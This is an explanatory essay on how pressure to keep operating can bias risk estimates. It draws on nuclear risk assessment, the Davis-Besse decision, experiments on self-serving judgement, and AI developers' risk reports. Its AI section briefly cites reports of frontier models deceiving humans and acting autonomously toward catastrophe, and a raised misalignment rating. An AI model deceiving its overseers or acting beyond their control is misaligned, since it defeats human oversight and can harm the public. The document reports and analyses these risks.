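# Production pressure and motivated reasoning in risk estimates for nuclear plants and AI models

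## What is a low-risk finding, and how can pressure to keep operating affect it?

A low-risk finding is a formal conclusion that a hazardous system is safe enough to operate or release. A licensee, the company licensed to run a nuclear plant, may submit one to keep a reactor running until its next planned shutdown. An AI developer may publish one alongside a new model. The organisation that estimates the danger usually also earns money from the system, so it works under production pressure, which is the push from schedule, revenue or competition to keep a system running or release it on time. In late 2001, for instance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run seven weeks past an inspection deadline. The plant's owner had an interest in finding that the delay carried little risk.

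An estimate can be correct despite an interest of that kind. Any bias the interest causes comes from particular choices people make while building the estimate, and those choices are easiest to see in the method nuclear engineers use.

### Probabilistic risk assessment in outline

Reactor cores melt too rarely for engineers to learn much about the risk by counting past meltdowns, so they use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which multiplies and adds the probabilities of the steps leading to an accident. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes a method that starts with an outcome to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the reactor core. Analysts list the initiating events that could cause it, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often each one happens. An event tree then traces the plant's response, with a branch wherever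 a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree shows which combinations of component failures would disable each system. Analysts assess human mistakes separately.

For every sequence that ends in core damage, the analysts multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of the failures that follow. Then they add the sequences up:

core damage frequency = sum over initiating events of (yearly frequency of the event × probability that the safety systems then fail)

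Core damage frequency is the expected number of core damage accidents per year of operation. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes it as the result of a "Level 1" assessment. Level 2 estimates the release of radioactivity, and Level 3 estimates its effects on health and property, with more uncertainty at each level.

A hypothetical reactor has only one pipe whose break could lead to core damage, and one emergency cooling system that must start when the pipe breaks. The regulator allows at most one core damage accident in 10,000 years of operation. Plants with this type of pipe have recorded three breaks in 300 plant-years, so an analyst uses a rate of 0.01 breaks a year. The cooling system has failed outright in one of 500 tests, so she uses a failure probability of 0.002. Multiplying the two gives 0.00002 core damage accidents a year, a fifth of the limit.

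A colleague goes through the same records. All three breaks happened at plants whose pipes have the same alloy as this one, and those plants account for only 100 of the 300 years, so he enters a break rate of 0.03 a year. The cooling pumps started late in two other tests, and he doubts that a late start would save the core, so he counts three failures in 500 tests and enters a failure probability of 0.006. Multiplying the two gives 0.00018 a year, which is nine times her result and nearly twice the limit. Neither of them has made anything up, and a reviewer could defend both readings.

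| Inputs | Core damage frequency | Chance of core damage in seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Both of her inputs | 1 in 50,000 per year | about 1 in 370,000 |
| Either input raised threefold | 1 in 17,000 per year | about 1 in 124,000 |
| Both inputs raised threefold | 1 in 5,600 per year | about 1 in 41,000 |

The last column needs some care. Idaho National Laboratory, in its training slides on the method, defines a frequency as the number of occurrences in a defined interval. It is a rate, and it becomes a probability only once someone states a period. If the rate f stays constant, the probability of at least one accident in a time t is 1 − e^(−ft), which for numbers this small is almost exactly f × t. Seven weeks is 7/52 of a year, or about 0.135, and multiplying by it gives the core damage probability for the period. (If a crack is growing, the rate is not constant, and the simple product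 of today's rate and the time understates the risk.)

The two kinds of figure describe the same danger, but the probability for a short period always looks smaller. The colleague's 1 in 41,000 covers only seven weeks, so it appears to meet a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 even though, on his inputs, the plant's yearly rate of risk is above that limit throughout the period. A regulator can reasonably judge a temporary condition by the total risk it adds, since a short exposure adds less. But that requires a limit written for short periods, and someone has to choose which limit applies.

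### Where judgement enters

The invented analysts disagreed about which data count, but someone has to decide which failures to model before any data come in. The NRC's description of its largest current assessment project lists five factors that set the scope of a PRA, including the plant's operating states and the kinds of initiating hazard. Any risk outside that scope is left out of the total, and readers can't tell from the total that it is missing. The NRC's guidance on uncertainty therefore treats modelling simplifications and screening, in which analysts drop contributors that look minor, as forms of "completeness uncertainty". Mistakes in a model's structure can also make the estimate too high. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, gives the example of a loss of outside power, which also stops the normal flow of feedwater. An analyst who adds the two as separate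 events counts some of the risk twice.

Analysts have limited room for choice when estimating how often ordinary components fail, because good records exist. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data* (St. Germain, 2014) describes how Idaho National Laboratory collects, codes and checks the operating history of US reactors for the regulator. The NRC also endorses a written standard for these assessments from two engineering societies. For rare events, analysts rely more on expert opinion. Devanney, a critic of the method, argues on his blog that with the right experts one can reach almost any target number. That seems too strong for pumps and valves with decades of test results, but fair where most of the estimate comes from opinion. He adds that when an inspection finds a fault, the plant and the NRC often calculate different values for the added risk. This difference alone doesn't show that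 the plant is biased, because the two use different models.

A properly done PRA yields a distribution of values, so someone has to decide whether to compare the mean, the median or a pessimistic value with the limit. The NRC describes two ways of staying safe despite the uncertainty: keep a margin wide enough to cover it, or reduce it with better models and data so that a smaller margin is enough. The second appeals to licensees because it lets them operate closer to the limit, though it may also be sound engineering. The NRC asks its own staff to understand how uncertainty affects the comparison with its acceptance guidelines, but leaves them to judge how much weight to give it.

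Pressure may most easily affect a finding through the decision about when to stop analysing, which looks innocent. A team that checks only unwelcome results removes errors in only one direction. Suppose the first result for the invented reactor is 0.00018. A team that wants to keep running will search the model for over-cautious assumptions, replace a few with realistic ones, get 0.00008 and stop. Every correction may be right. But if the first result had been 0.00002, nobody would have searched, and any mistakes that made the number too low would have stayed in.

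Pressure to keep operating can also influence who bears the burden of proof, without changing the risk estimate. The two analysts' results lie on either side of the limit. That disagreement is a reason to shut the plant down if the licensee must show that it is safe, but a reason to let it run if the regulator must show that it is unsafe.

### Four explanations for an estimate that proves too low

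If the invented plant ran on the lower estimate and its core was damaged in the fifth week, several explanations would be possible. The analyst may have made an honest error because she did not know that the alloy mattered and would not have learned this from an ordinary search. She may have fallen into motivated reasoning, reaching the conclusion she wanted by searching for, weighing or questioning evidence unevenly, without intending to deceive. In that case, she would have argued hard against counting the late pump starts but accepted the 300 plant-years without question. She may have deliberately misstated the risk, writing down the lower figure while believing the higher one. Or her estimate may have been correct and the plant had very bad luck.

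One accident cannot rule out bad luck as a defence of a low estimate, but it can make that defence less plausible. An accident within the seven weeks is nine times as probable on the colleague's inputs as on hers, so anyone who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right beforehand should afterwards be about 90 per cent confident in his. An uneventful seven weeks would barely change the odds, because both estimates make it more than 99.99 per cent likely. Most periods are uneventful. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that, with one exception in four decades, equipment problems and near misses at nuclear plants did not end in core damage. Experience across many plants is more informative than one plant's record. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) examined for the NRC the questions that accidents, including Fukushima, raise about the need for PRA. But events will almost never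 test an estimate for one plant over one short period.

Evidence for motivated reasoning therefore has to come mostly from the way people made the estimate. One clue is whether the errors lean the same way. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, some raise the result and others lower it, and the typical combined error is a factor of about 12 (three to the power of the square root of five). If all five errors lean the same way, the combined error is a factor of 243. A long run of choices that all favour operation is hard to explain by chance, but an honest mistake can also produce one, such as a wrong belief about corrosion that affects several inputs. Drafts, memos and emails are better evidence if they show whether the team asked the same questions about welcome and unwelcome data. To prove misstatement, an investigator also needs some record of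 what the author believed at the time.

The four can also combine within one organisation. If a manager collects three honest estimates and submits only the lowest, the finding is biased even though no analyst reasoned badly. Experiments can test whether a financial stake alone is enough to skew an individual's judgement.

### Bias in the other direction

Incentives can also make risk estimates too high. A consultant who sells repairs gains when clients are alarmed, and an inspector whose superiors punish missed cracks but never needless shutdowns has a reason to see cracks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has described accepting false alarms deliberately. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says the company wants its filters to miss almost no attempt to get help with biological weapons, and so accepts that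 they block a good deal of legitimate biology. This policy need not bias the risk estimate, as long as the company judges how likely a request is to be dangerous separately from deciding whether to block it. If people raise the probability to justify their caution, the estimate is biased upwards.

The occasion also affects how a company describes risk. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports the dangers that Anthropic listed for prospective investors, from weapons development to AI agents that act before anyone can stop them. A company that fails to warn investors of a danger risks being sued, while an excessive warning does it little harm. Such a list need not contradict a low-risk finding, because it describes what could happen without estimating how likely it is.

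### Findings about AI models

AI developers publish low-risk findings in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks, and sometimes in longer risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that their company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used nearly the same words for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026 the company raised its rating for misalignment, meaning model behaviour at odds with what its developers intend, from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese news report ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

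AI models can be compared with nuclear plants because the developer builds the model, sells it and argues for its safety, and because the same judgements recur. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the case for low misalignment risk rests on eight claims. One is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which raises the completeness problem again, the question of which failures the risk analysis includes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the argument using only the company's own report. An error in one finding can also carry over to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on the judgement that the model is no more capable overall than an earlier one, Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as very low risk.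 If that earlier rating was too low, the later one probably is as well.

The comparison is weak on arithmetic because Anthropic's claims carry labels such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and no rule exists for multiplying one by the other. A ninefold change in the estimate, enough to move the invented reactor across its limit, could leave a label of "low" unchanged. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down every assumption. According to the paper, exact probabilities are out of reach for AI, partly because nobody can break a neural network down into components with known failure rates, as engineers do with a power grid.

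AI developers also lack good data for estimating risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that classical PRA assumes people can specify the ways a system fails in advance, whereas a language model working in an open-ended setting can fail in ways that hide the error. Tests of a model's abilities show whether a dangerous capability exists, but not how often anyone will use it or how much harm would follow. The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper also worried that incident records are skewed, in part because developers publicise successes more than failures. So a developer has more room for judgement than a reactor's licensee, and production pressure can influence the finding at more points. An outsider who suspects that it did has no stated probability to recalculate and few recorded failures to compare the finding with.

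## Can a stake in the answer change an estimate without anyone lying?

An engineer who would like her reactor to be safe can believe that it is only if she has reasons that would convince her, and probably her colleagues, that she has judged the matter fairly. This limit is central to Kunda's (1990) account of how wishes affect beliefs in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. She proposed that people who only want to be accurate reason in whatever way seems most appropriate, whereas people who want a particular conclusion favour the memories and tests most likely to produce it, but can reach it only if they can construct a justification that looks reasonable.

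If Kunda is right, bias should grow with the room for judgement. The analyst in the invented example could defend counting 300 plant-years of pipe records instead of 100, so a wish to keep the plant running might have influenced her choice. But if the cooling system had failed in 200 of its 500 tests, she could not have justified a failure probability of 0.002, however much she wanted to.

### Checking the unwelcome answer harder

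In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how a preference affects the search for evidence. Decision Science News, a blog about research on decisions, describes a task in which people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. People who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while people who liked him kept looking for a reason to say something nice. Their verdicts could therefore differ even if everyone read the cards correctly.

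A team that looks for mistakes only in unwelcome risk estimates has the same habit, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can matter. Suppose a reactor's true core damage frequency is a little above the limit, and ordinary error gives any single analysis a 30 per cent chance of coming out below it. A team that runs one analysis and accepts the answer has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly finding the plant safe enough. A team that reworks only the unwelcome answers has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, of reaching a low-risk finding within three attempts. (The calculation treats the errors in the three attempts as independent. Real reworkings share most of their inputs, so the increase would be smaller.)

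### Experiments that put people on a side

Researchers can test whether a stake causes bias by giving people identical evidence, assigning them to opposing sides at random and comparing their answers. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues did this with a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Each participant took the role of plaintiff or defendant, read the same case file and predicted what a judge would award (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff 1998). In a version with undergraduates and law students from two universities, participants' predictions favoured their own side, and so did their views of what settlement would be fair.

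The participants then had to negotiate, and the more biased their judgements were, the more often they failed to settle. That suggests they weren't just bluffing, because a bargainer who privately held a realistic view of the award could still have accepted a realistic offer. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to people evaluating the information selectively, and report that correcting it made deadlock less common. Stark and Milyavsky later used the design with a larger group, 468 students at twelve US law schools, to study who is most prone to the bias. They take it as established that lawyers and law students, on average, make self-serving judgements of fairness.

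Auditors are closer to risk analysts, because they have a professional duty to be impartial. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm five problems that the accounting rules did not clearly settle, and asked whether the accounts complied with the rules. Half were told they were working for the company whose accounts they were judging, and half for an outside investor. Excluding nine auditors who later withdrew their answers, those working for the company approved 29 per cent of the accounts on average, and those working for the investor approved 21 per cent. If the role made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 27 such experiments (p = 0.037).

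Psychologists usually express such a gap as d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Here d is about 0.37. If the answers followed a bell curve, an auditor picked at random from the company's side would be more lenient than one picked at random from the investor's side about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

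The auditors also said what they thought the correct accounting would be. Their answers differed in the same direction, but Moore and colleagues call the difference non-significant, with p = 0.081. The test statistic printed next to that figure corresponds to a p of about 0.046, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

An auditor might approve a client's accounts despite privately doubting them, so Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment. They put 112 paid volunteers in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their own side on the value of a company for sale. They then wrote down a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of the figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The bonus gave agents who had been exaggerating a reason to report what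 they believed. The panel valued the company at $14 million. The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a standardized difference (d) of about 1.2.

The agents knew that their role had some influence but badly underestimated it. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment with another 112 people, 57 per cent of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 per cent were that close.

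Agents whose pay rose or fell with the sale price were not detectably more biased than agents on a flat fee. With only 56 agents spread over six conditions, Moore and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. But every agent in the third experiment earned a flat $9, and the gap between the sides was still about $5 million. An engineer on a fixed salary may therefore be just as prone to bias as one whose pay depends on the plant's output.

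### Forensic experts who scored the same offenders

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists do work like a risk analyst's. They read a file, rate the person on a list of items and produce a score that helps a court decide whether someone is too dangerous to release. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 of them to score offenders in what the experts believed was a real case.

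Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The researchers offered free training in two common instruments to experts who would come back and score files for an out-of-state "justice system" at $100 each. One instrument, the PCL-R, is a checklist of psychopathic traits that the clinician rates. The other, the Static-99, estimates the likelihood of sexual and violent reoffending and leaves the scorer less discretion. When the experts returned three weeks later, each met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. He told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defence. All then scored the same three offenders from real past cases, and some scored a fourth. Only four experts guessed the case was a sham.

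In all three main cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave average PCL-R scores about three points higher than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effects reached a d of 0.85. With an effect that large, and on the same bell-curve assumption as before, a random prosecution expert would give a higher score than a random defence expert about 73 per cent of the time.

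The researchers also compared every possible pair of experts from opposite sides, because an average can hide how far two experts in one courtroom might disagree. In 29 per cent of the pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce a gap of this size and direction in fewer than 3 per cent of pairs. In research settings, two people who score the same offender come within two points of each other 92 per cent of the time. A six-point difference can matter a good deal, because evaluators usually treat a score of 30 or more as a sign of danger.

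Some experts showed no sign of the bias, according to UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*, a release from the university where Murrie works. The bias was also weaker on the Static-99 than on the PCL-R. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* attributes the difference to the amount of clinical inference the PCL-R requires, which fits Kunda's view that people need enough leeway to justify the conclusion they want. The Static-99 scores still leaned the same way, so a structured method reduced the bias without removing it.

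When the researchers later sent the participants their scores, most still thought the problem lay with other people. Publicly employed experts suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected veterans. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, describe a similar process among auditors, which they call "moral seduction". They argue that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If that is right, a risk analyst's sincere statement that revenue played no part in her estimate is poor evidence that it didn't.

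### Attempts to repeat the result

The forensic experiment would be hard to repeat exactly because it depended on fooling a small profession, and Boccaccini doubts that its members will ever believe his team again. Researchers have instead tried related designs with people playing the part of an expert, with mixed results. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reviews two such attempts. Sauerland and colleagues produced the bias by giving participants letters from opposing sides, but Arbiyah and colleagues could not produce it with the same letters.

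In an experiment, Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous file about suspected child sexual abuse. Each participant first read a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and after reading the file rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100. Those working for the alleged victim's lawyer gave an average rating of about 27, and those working for the defence about 20. The difference across the three groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.060).

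Participants working for the defence were slightly more likely to pick out points that undermined the allegation, although the result was barely significant (p = 0.047). The side people worked for may therefore have affected which facts they noticed more than what they concluded. The two researchers had committed to their hypotheses in advance, which makes chance findings less likely, but they recruited fewer people than the 206 they had planned. With a sample of this size, a result that narrowly misses significance is weak evidence that there is no effect.

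Half of the participants also had to use a structured method from intelligence analysis, entering each piece of evidence in a table and marking whether it fitted each rival explanation. The method did not significantly change the ratings or the choice of evidence. Sauerland and colleagues had told people to consider information on both sides, but this did not remove the bias either.

Together, these studies make it likely that having a side can bias a professional's judgement, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The d of 0.85 is the top of a range from one experiment, and the later results suggest the typical effect is smaller, at least among people who know they are only playing a role.

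### How careful people can produce a biased total

Small biases in several people's judgements can compound in a risk assessment. Suppose four specialists each supply one input to a calculation that multiplies the four together, and each chooses a value 25 per cent below the one a neutral colleague would have chosen. Each choice would seem reasonable, since the uncertainty in each input may be far larger than that. But the product is 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, of the neutral result. The person who does the multiplication may have no preference about the result, and she cannot detect the bias if each input arrives as a single number with a sensible explanation.

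If three independent analyses are each as likely to be too low as too high, the lowest will be too low seven times out of eight. A manager who submits only that one may have picked it because he finds it the most realistic, not because it is the lowest. But if he makes that judgement under pressure to keep the plant running, it is open to the same influence as an auditor's.

An organisation also chooses its analysts, and analysts choose where to work. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whom they would work for in capital cases. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty most strongly. Another 42 would refuse all such work, and on average they supported the death penalty less than the 140 who would work for anyone.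 Nobody would work only for the prosecution. These answers are stated intentions, and many of the people Neal contacted did not reply. Something similar could plausibly happen in engineering. If the people who worry most about a technology avoid working for the companies that run it, those companies' risk estimates will tend to be low even if nobody puts pressure on the analysts.

### The objection from prior beliefs

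Someone with no stake in the answer may also check unwelcome evidence more closely because she finds it surprising. Suppose a test for corrosion gives a positive reading on 80 per cent of corroded pipes and 10 per cent of sound ones. An engineer whose plant has passed every inspection for twenty years might initially think corrosion is 1 per cent likely. A positive reading should raise her estimate to about 7 per cent, and it makes sense for her to check the instrument before she recommends a shutdown. An inspector who has just seen corrosion at a similar plant might start at 30 per cent, and the same reading should raise his estimate to 77 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, but to an outsider she looks like she is explaining away bad news. Edwards and Smith (1996) describe it as widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people examine evidence.

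Much of what looks like motivated reasoning in a real company could therefore be rational updating from different starting points. This objection also partly applies to the card experiment, since people may honestly expect less of someone they dislike. It doesn't apply to the bargaining, auditor and forensic experiments, because the researchers assigned the sides at random, which would have spread any differences in prior belief across both sides. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps as large as those in the forensic scores.

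People randomly assigned to a side can still learn something from it. Murrie's experts heard a lawyer's pitch, and a trusting expert might have taken it as evidence about the offenders. But a lawyer can be expected to argue for his own side whatever the offenders are like, so a rational expert should have given the pitch little weight. In the company-valuation experiment, agents saw their own client's estimate before giving theirs, but the gap remained after Moore and colleagues adjusted for those estimates. This doubt applies least to the bargaining experiment, because both sides worked from the same file.

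Nobody assigns engineers to power companies at random, so an investigator needs another way to tell whether an engineer's judgment reflects her wishes or her prior beliefs. The best test is a result that is both welcome and surprising, such as an unexpectedly low risk estimate. An engineer guided by her prior beliefs should check that estimate as carefully as an unexpectedly high one. If she checks only the high one, her prior beliefs can't explain the difference.

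### From the laboratory to the engineering office

Engineers who assess a reactor work under conditions that none of these experiments reproduced. They may spend months on a question that the forensic experts handled in one session. The extra time lets colleagues find mistakes, but it also gives a motivated analyst longer to find a respectable argument, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Engineers can also lose their careers over a bad estimate, and those who work at the plant could be hurt in an accident. Moore and colleagues doubt that penalties are much of a safeguard, because punishment is remote and uncertain while the client is close at hand. A field experiment that changed who paid working auditors is closer to real conditions, but the auditors weren't estimating the chance of a rare disaster.

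The absolute figures do not transfer well to real audits either. The auditors in the experiment rejected nearly three quarters of the accounts, whereas real auditors approve the vast majority. Moore and colleagues had deliberately chosen examples of aggressive accounting. The participants were also wary, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and because the consent form they signed had "bias" in its title.

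The forensic experiment also measured how far apart the two opposing sides' scores were, not how far either side was from the truth. If both sides were equally biased, each was only about a point and a half from a neutral score. A licensee's risk estimate has no opposing expert's estimate to compare it with, and an effect measured in points on a psychopathy checklist can't be converted into a factor on a core damage frequency. Even if all these results are correct, they can't be used to decide whether to multiply a company's estimate by 1.1 or by 10.

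## Did concern about cost drive the Davis-Besse decision?

FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, would lose money if the reactor shut down early. The NRC would not, but one of its official goals was to spare licensees unnecessary expense. Because cost mattered to them for different reasons, each party's motives need separate evidence.

In August 2001 the NRC sent the owners of 69 reactors a bulletin asking about their nozzles, the metal tubes through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel. Nozzles at other plants had cracked, and one that broke off could let cooling water escape. The NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002, and the NRC accepted 16 February as a compromise. Workers then found the cracked nozzles they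 expected, but also an unexpected cavity where leaking boric acid had eaten through six inches of steel in the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

### Cost and schedule at FirstEnergy

The best evidence about FirstEnergy comes from long before the deadline. Workers could see and clean the reactor lid only through 18 five-by-seven-inch openings in the structure around it. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the investigative arm of Congress, reports that after workers discovered the cavity, the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had put off modifying this structure for over a decade, mainly because of cost. The NRC also learned that workers had left some boric acid on the lid because the restart schedule limited how much they could clean off, and that the plant routinely restarted with leaking valves and control rod mechanisms.

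These choices reduced what FirstEnergy could know about its reactor. According to *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision* (2002), a report by critics who had obtained internal NRC records, the company's inspections missed 4 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 19 in 1998 and 24 in 2000. The company explained that boric acid deposits had hidden them. FirstEnergy nevertheless cited all three inspections as evidence that it could safely run the reactor past the deadline. Production pressure can thus make a low-risk finding less reliable years before anyone calculates the risk, because the analysts never get the observations that might have worried them.

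The company later accepted much of this diagnosis. Lew Myers, the executive in charge of restarting the plant, admitted in 2002 that it had put production ahead of safety for a decade, according to the Ohio broadcaster Ideastream. In CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, a spokesman said that ten managers and executives had left as a result. FirstEnergy had an incentive to admit fault, because it needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, and blaming people who had left was one way to show that it had changed.

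Missing the corrosion could have been an honest mistake, though that would not explain the postponed work. In *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*, Bergendahl (2002) told the NRC on the company's behalf that acid had probably been corroding the lid for several years without anyone recognising it. Joints above the lid had leaked before, so engineers had an explanation for the deposits, and GAO's consultants found that NRC staff believed it too. Nuclear Engineering International reported that such corrosion might begin below the surface, where a visual inspection could miss it. But thoroughly cleaning the lid would have made new leaks easier to trace, and FirstEnergy repeatedly restarted the reactor without doing so.

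In the autumn of 2001 FirstEnergy openly cited cost in arguing against an early shutdown. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the NRC's Inspector General, describes the discussions. Managers told senior officials how expensive it would be to shut down for an inspection and again for refuelling a few months later. They also raised Ohio's winter electricity supply, the shortage of inspection crews and the extra radiation that inspectors would receive. But the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company told the NRC that he would close the plant before 31 December if the agency's staff remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would be enough.

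The company also did not deny that the reactor was probably leaking. According to the campaign group NIRS, an internal NRC message of 8 November records that a FirstEnergy vice president acknowledged a "high likelihood" of leaks. In its own analysis, the company estimated that one to nine nozzles were leaking, although the plant's licence allowed no leaks of this kind. FirstEnergy argued that the leaks would not cause an accident before the spring.

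The Inspector General does not say how much an early shutdown would have cost. Replacement electricity during the later outage cost about $10 million a month, according to Ideastream. At that rate, a shutdown for the 47 days between 31 December and 16 February would have cost roughly $15 million, plus the cost of the inspection. The actual outage had cost about $400 million by December 2002, and the NRC did not approve a restart until March 2004.

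The mistakes that cost FirstEnergy $400 million were the postponed modifications and the unfinished cleaning, not the attempt to save $15 million by delaying the shutdown. The cavity had been growing for years, so a shutdown on 31 December would probably have revealed it and started the long outage seven weeks sooner.

Whether anyone at FirstEnergy deliberately misled the regulator is a separate question from whether motivated reasoning was involved. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2003) mentions an investigation into possible wilful violations and the accuracy of information. GAO did not review the company's role because that investigation and one by the Justice Department were still open. Criminal cases and a settlement followed, and cases of that kind depend on deliberate misstatement.

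FirstEnergy later supported an insurance claim with a consultant's report, which reportedly argued that the corrosion had been much faster than the company's own root cause analysis had found. Faster corrosion would have given managers less time to notice it, which would have suited a company seeking payment. New analysis could also have justified the different conclusion. The difference is a reason to ask why each report was written, but it can't show what anyone believed in 2001.

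The evidence is strong that cost and schedule limited FirstEnergy's inspections and that cost was one reason it wanted the delay. But none of it shows whether the engineers who calculated the risk chose favourable inputs.

### The Inspector General's findings and the Commission's reply

The Inspector General investigated the NRC after a complaint from the Union of Concerned Scientists and published five findings on 30 December 2002. Nine days later, the NRC's chairman replied for the whole Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003). He accepted part of one finding and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

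| The Inspector General's finding | Meserve's reply |
|---|---|
| A wish to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy largely explains why the company sought the delay and the staff allowed it. The delay defeated the purpose of the August request, which was timely inspection. | The NRC considers cost only once it is satisfied about safety. The staff agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern, and the August request let licensees justify a later date. |
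| The staff chose 31 December for practical reasons, then tried unsuccessfully to defend it as a safety limit. | The inspection was going to happen either way. The only open question was when, and the staff used reasonable judgement. |
| The NRC appears to have informally required absolute proof of a safety problem before closing a plant, although a lack of reasonable assurance is enough. | The report gives no basis for this. The staff focused on reasonable assurance, and an order on that basis needs no absolute proof. |
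| The head of reactor regulation sent the commissioners a strongly argued shutdown order, but later said he had never intended to issue it because he lacked a regulatory basis. | No senior member of staff recalls him raising such doubts. The basis existed, and the order would have gone out if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. |
| The staff documented the case for closing the plant, but then accepted precautions they did not fully understand and kept no record of their analysis. | This is partly correct. The staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure both sides understood the precautions, but the misunderstanding did not affect the risk assessment. |

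Nobody disputes that cost played some part. Staff told the Inspector General that they chose 31 December partly to give plants time to plan the work without undue expense. Samuel Collins, the head of reactor regulation, made the final decision and later defended it at a public meeting. According to Ideastream, he said the staff first decided that the plant could keep running, and considered the company's finances only when deciding for how long. If that is right, the NRC openly used cost to choose between options it already considered safe. The dispute is over whether cost also made it easier for the NRC to consider them safe.

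The Inspector General's office did not claim that concern about cost had driven the decision. George Mulley, a senior official in the office, told the trade magazine ENR that the report was not an accusation that the staff had given money too much weight or sacrificed public safety. His statement is hard to reconcile with the tone of the finding on cost, but it fits the wording. The finding gives the same explanation for the company's request and the staff's consent, and the evidence is much stronger for the request.

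GAO searched the NRC's records and found nothing to support or refute the financial motive. That does little to clear the staff, because they kept no minutes of the meeting where they made the decision, no list of who attended and no record of how people voted.

### What the staff agreed on

Meserve's main defence is the staff's unanimous view, but the Inspector General reports that they were divided at first. On 28 November, after FirstEnergy had presented its offer, about 12 to 16 staff discussed it for several hours. An associate director asked them to choose between accepting the offer and issuing the shutdown order, and three voted for the order. The associate director then asked whether they thought a nozzle would break off, or some other serious event would occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely and that no significant safety concern ruled out running the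 plant until then.

A person can believe without contradiction that an accident is unlikely and that the plant should close. If the chance of losing the reactor's cooling water within seven weeks is 1 in 100, the loss is unlikely, but a regulator could still find the risk far too high. The draft order was based on a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe, which is a different test from expecting an accident. So the staff may have become unanimous partly because the question had become easier to agree on. Meserve does not mention the earlier vote.

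The associate director may only have wanted to learn how serious the disagreement was. Collins also spoke to the three dissenters afterwards, as a careful manager would, and they told him they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. They had joined a statement that there was no significant safety concern, which is closer to the legal test than a prediction about accidents would be. But without minutes, nobody can tell whether the discussion persuaded them or they just stopped objecting.

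### Who had to prove what

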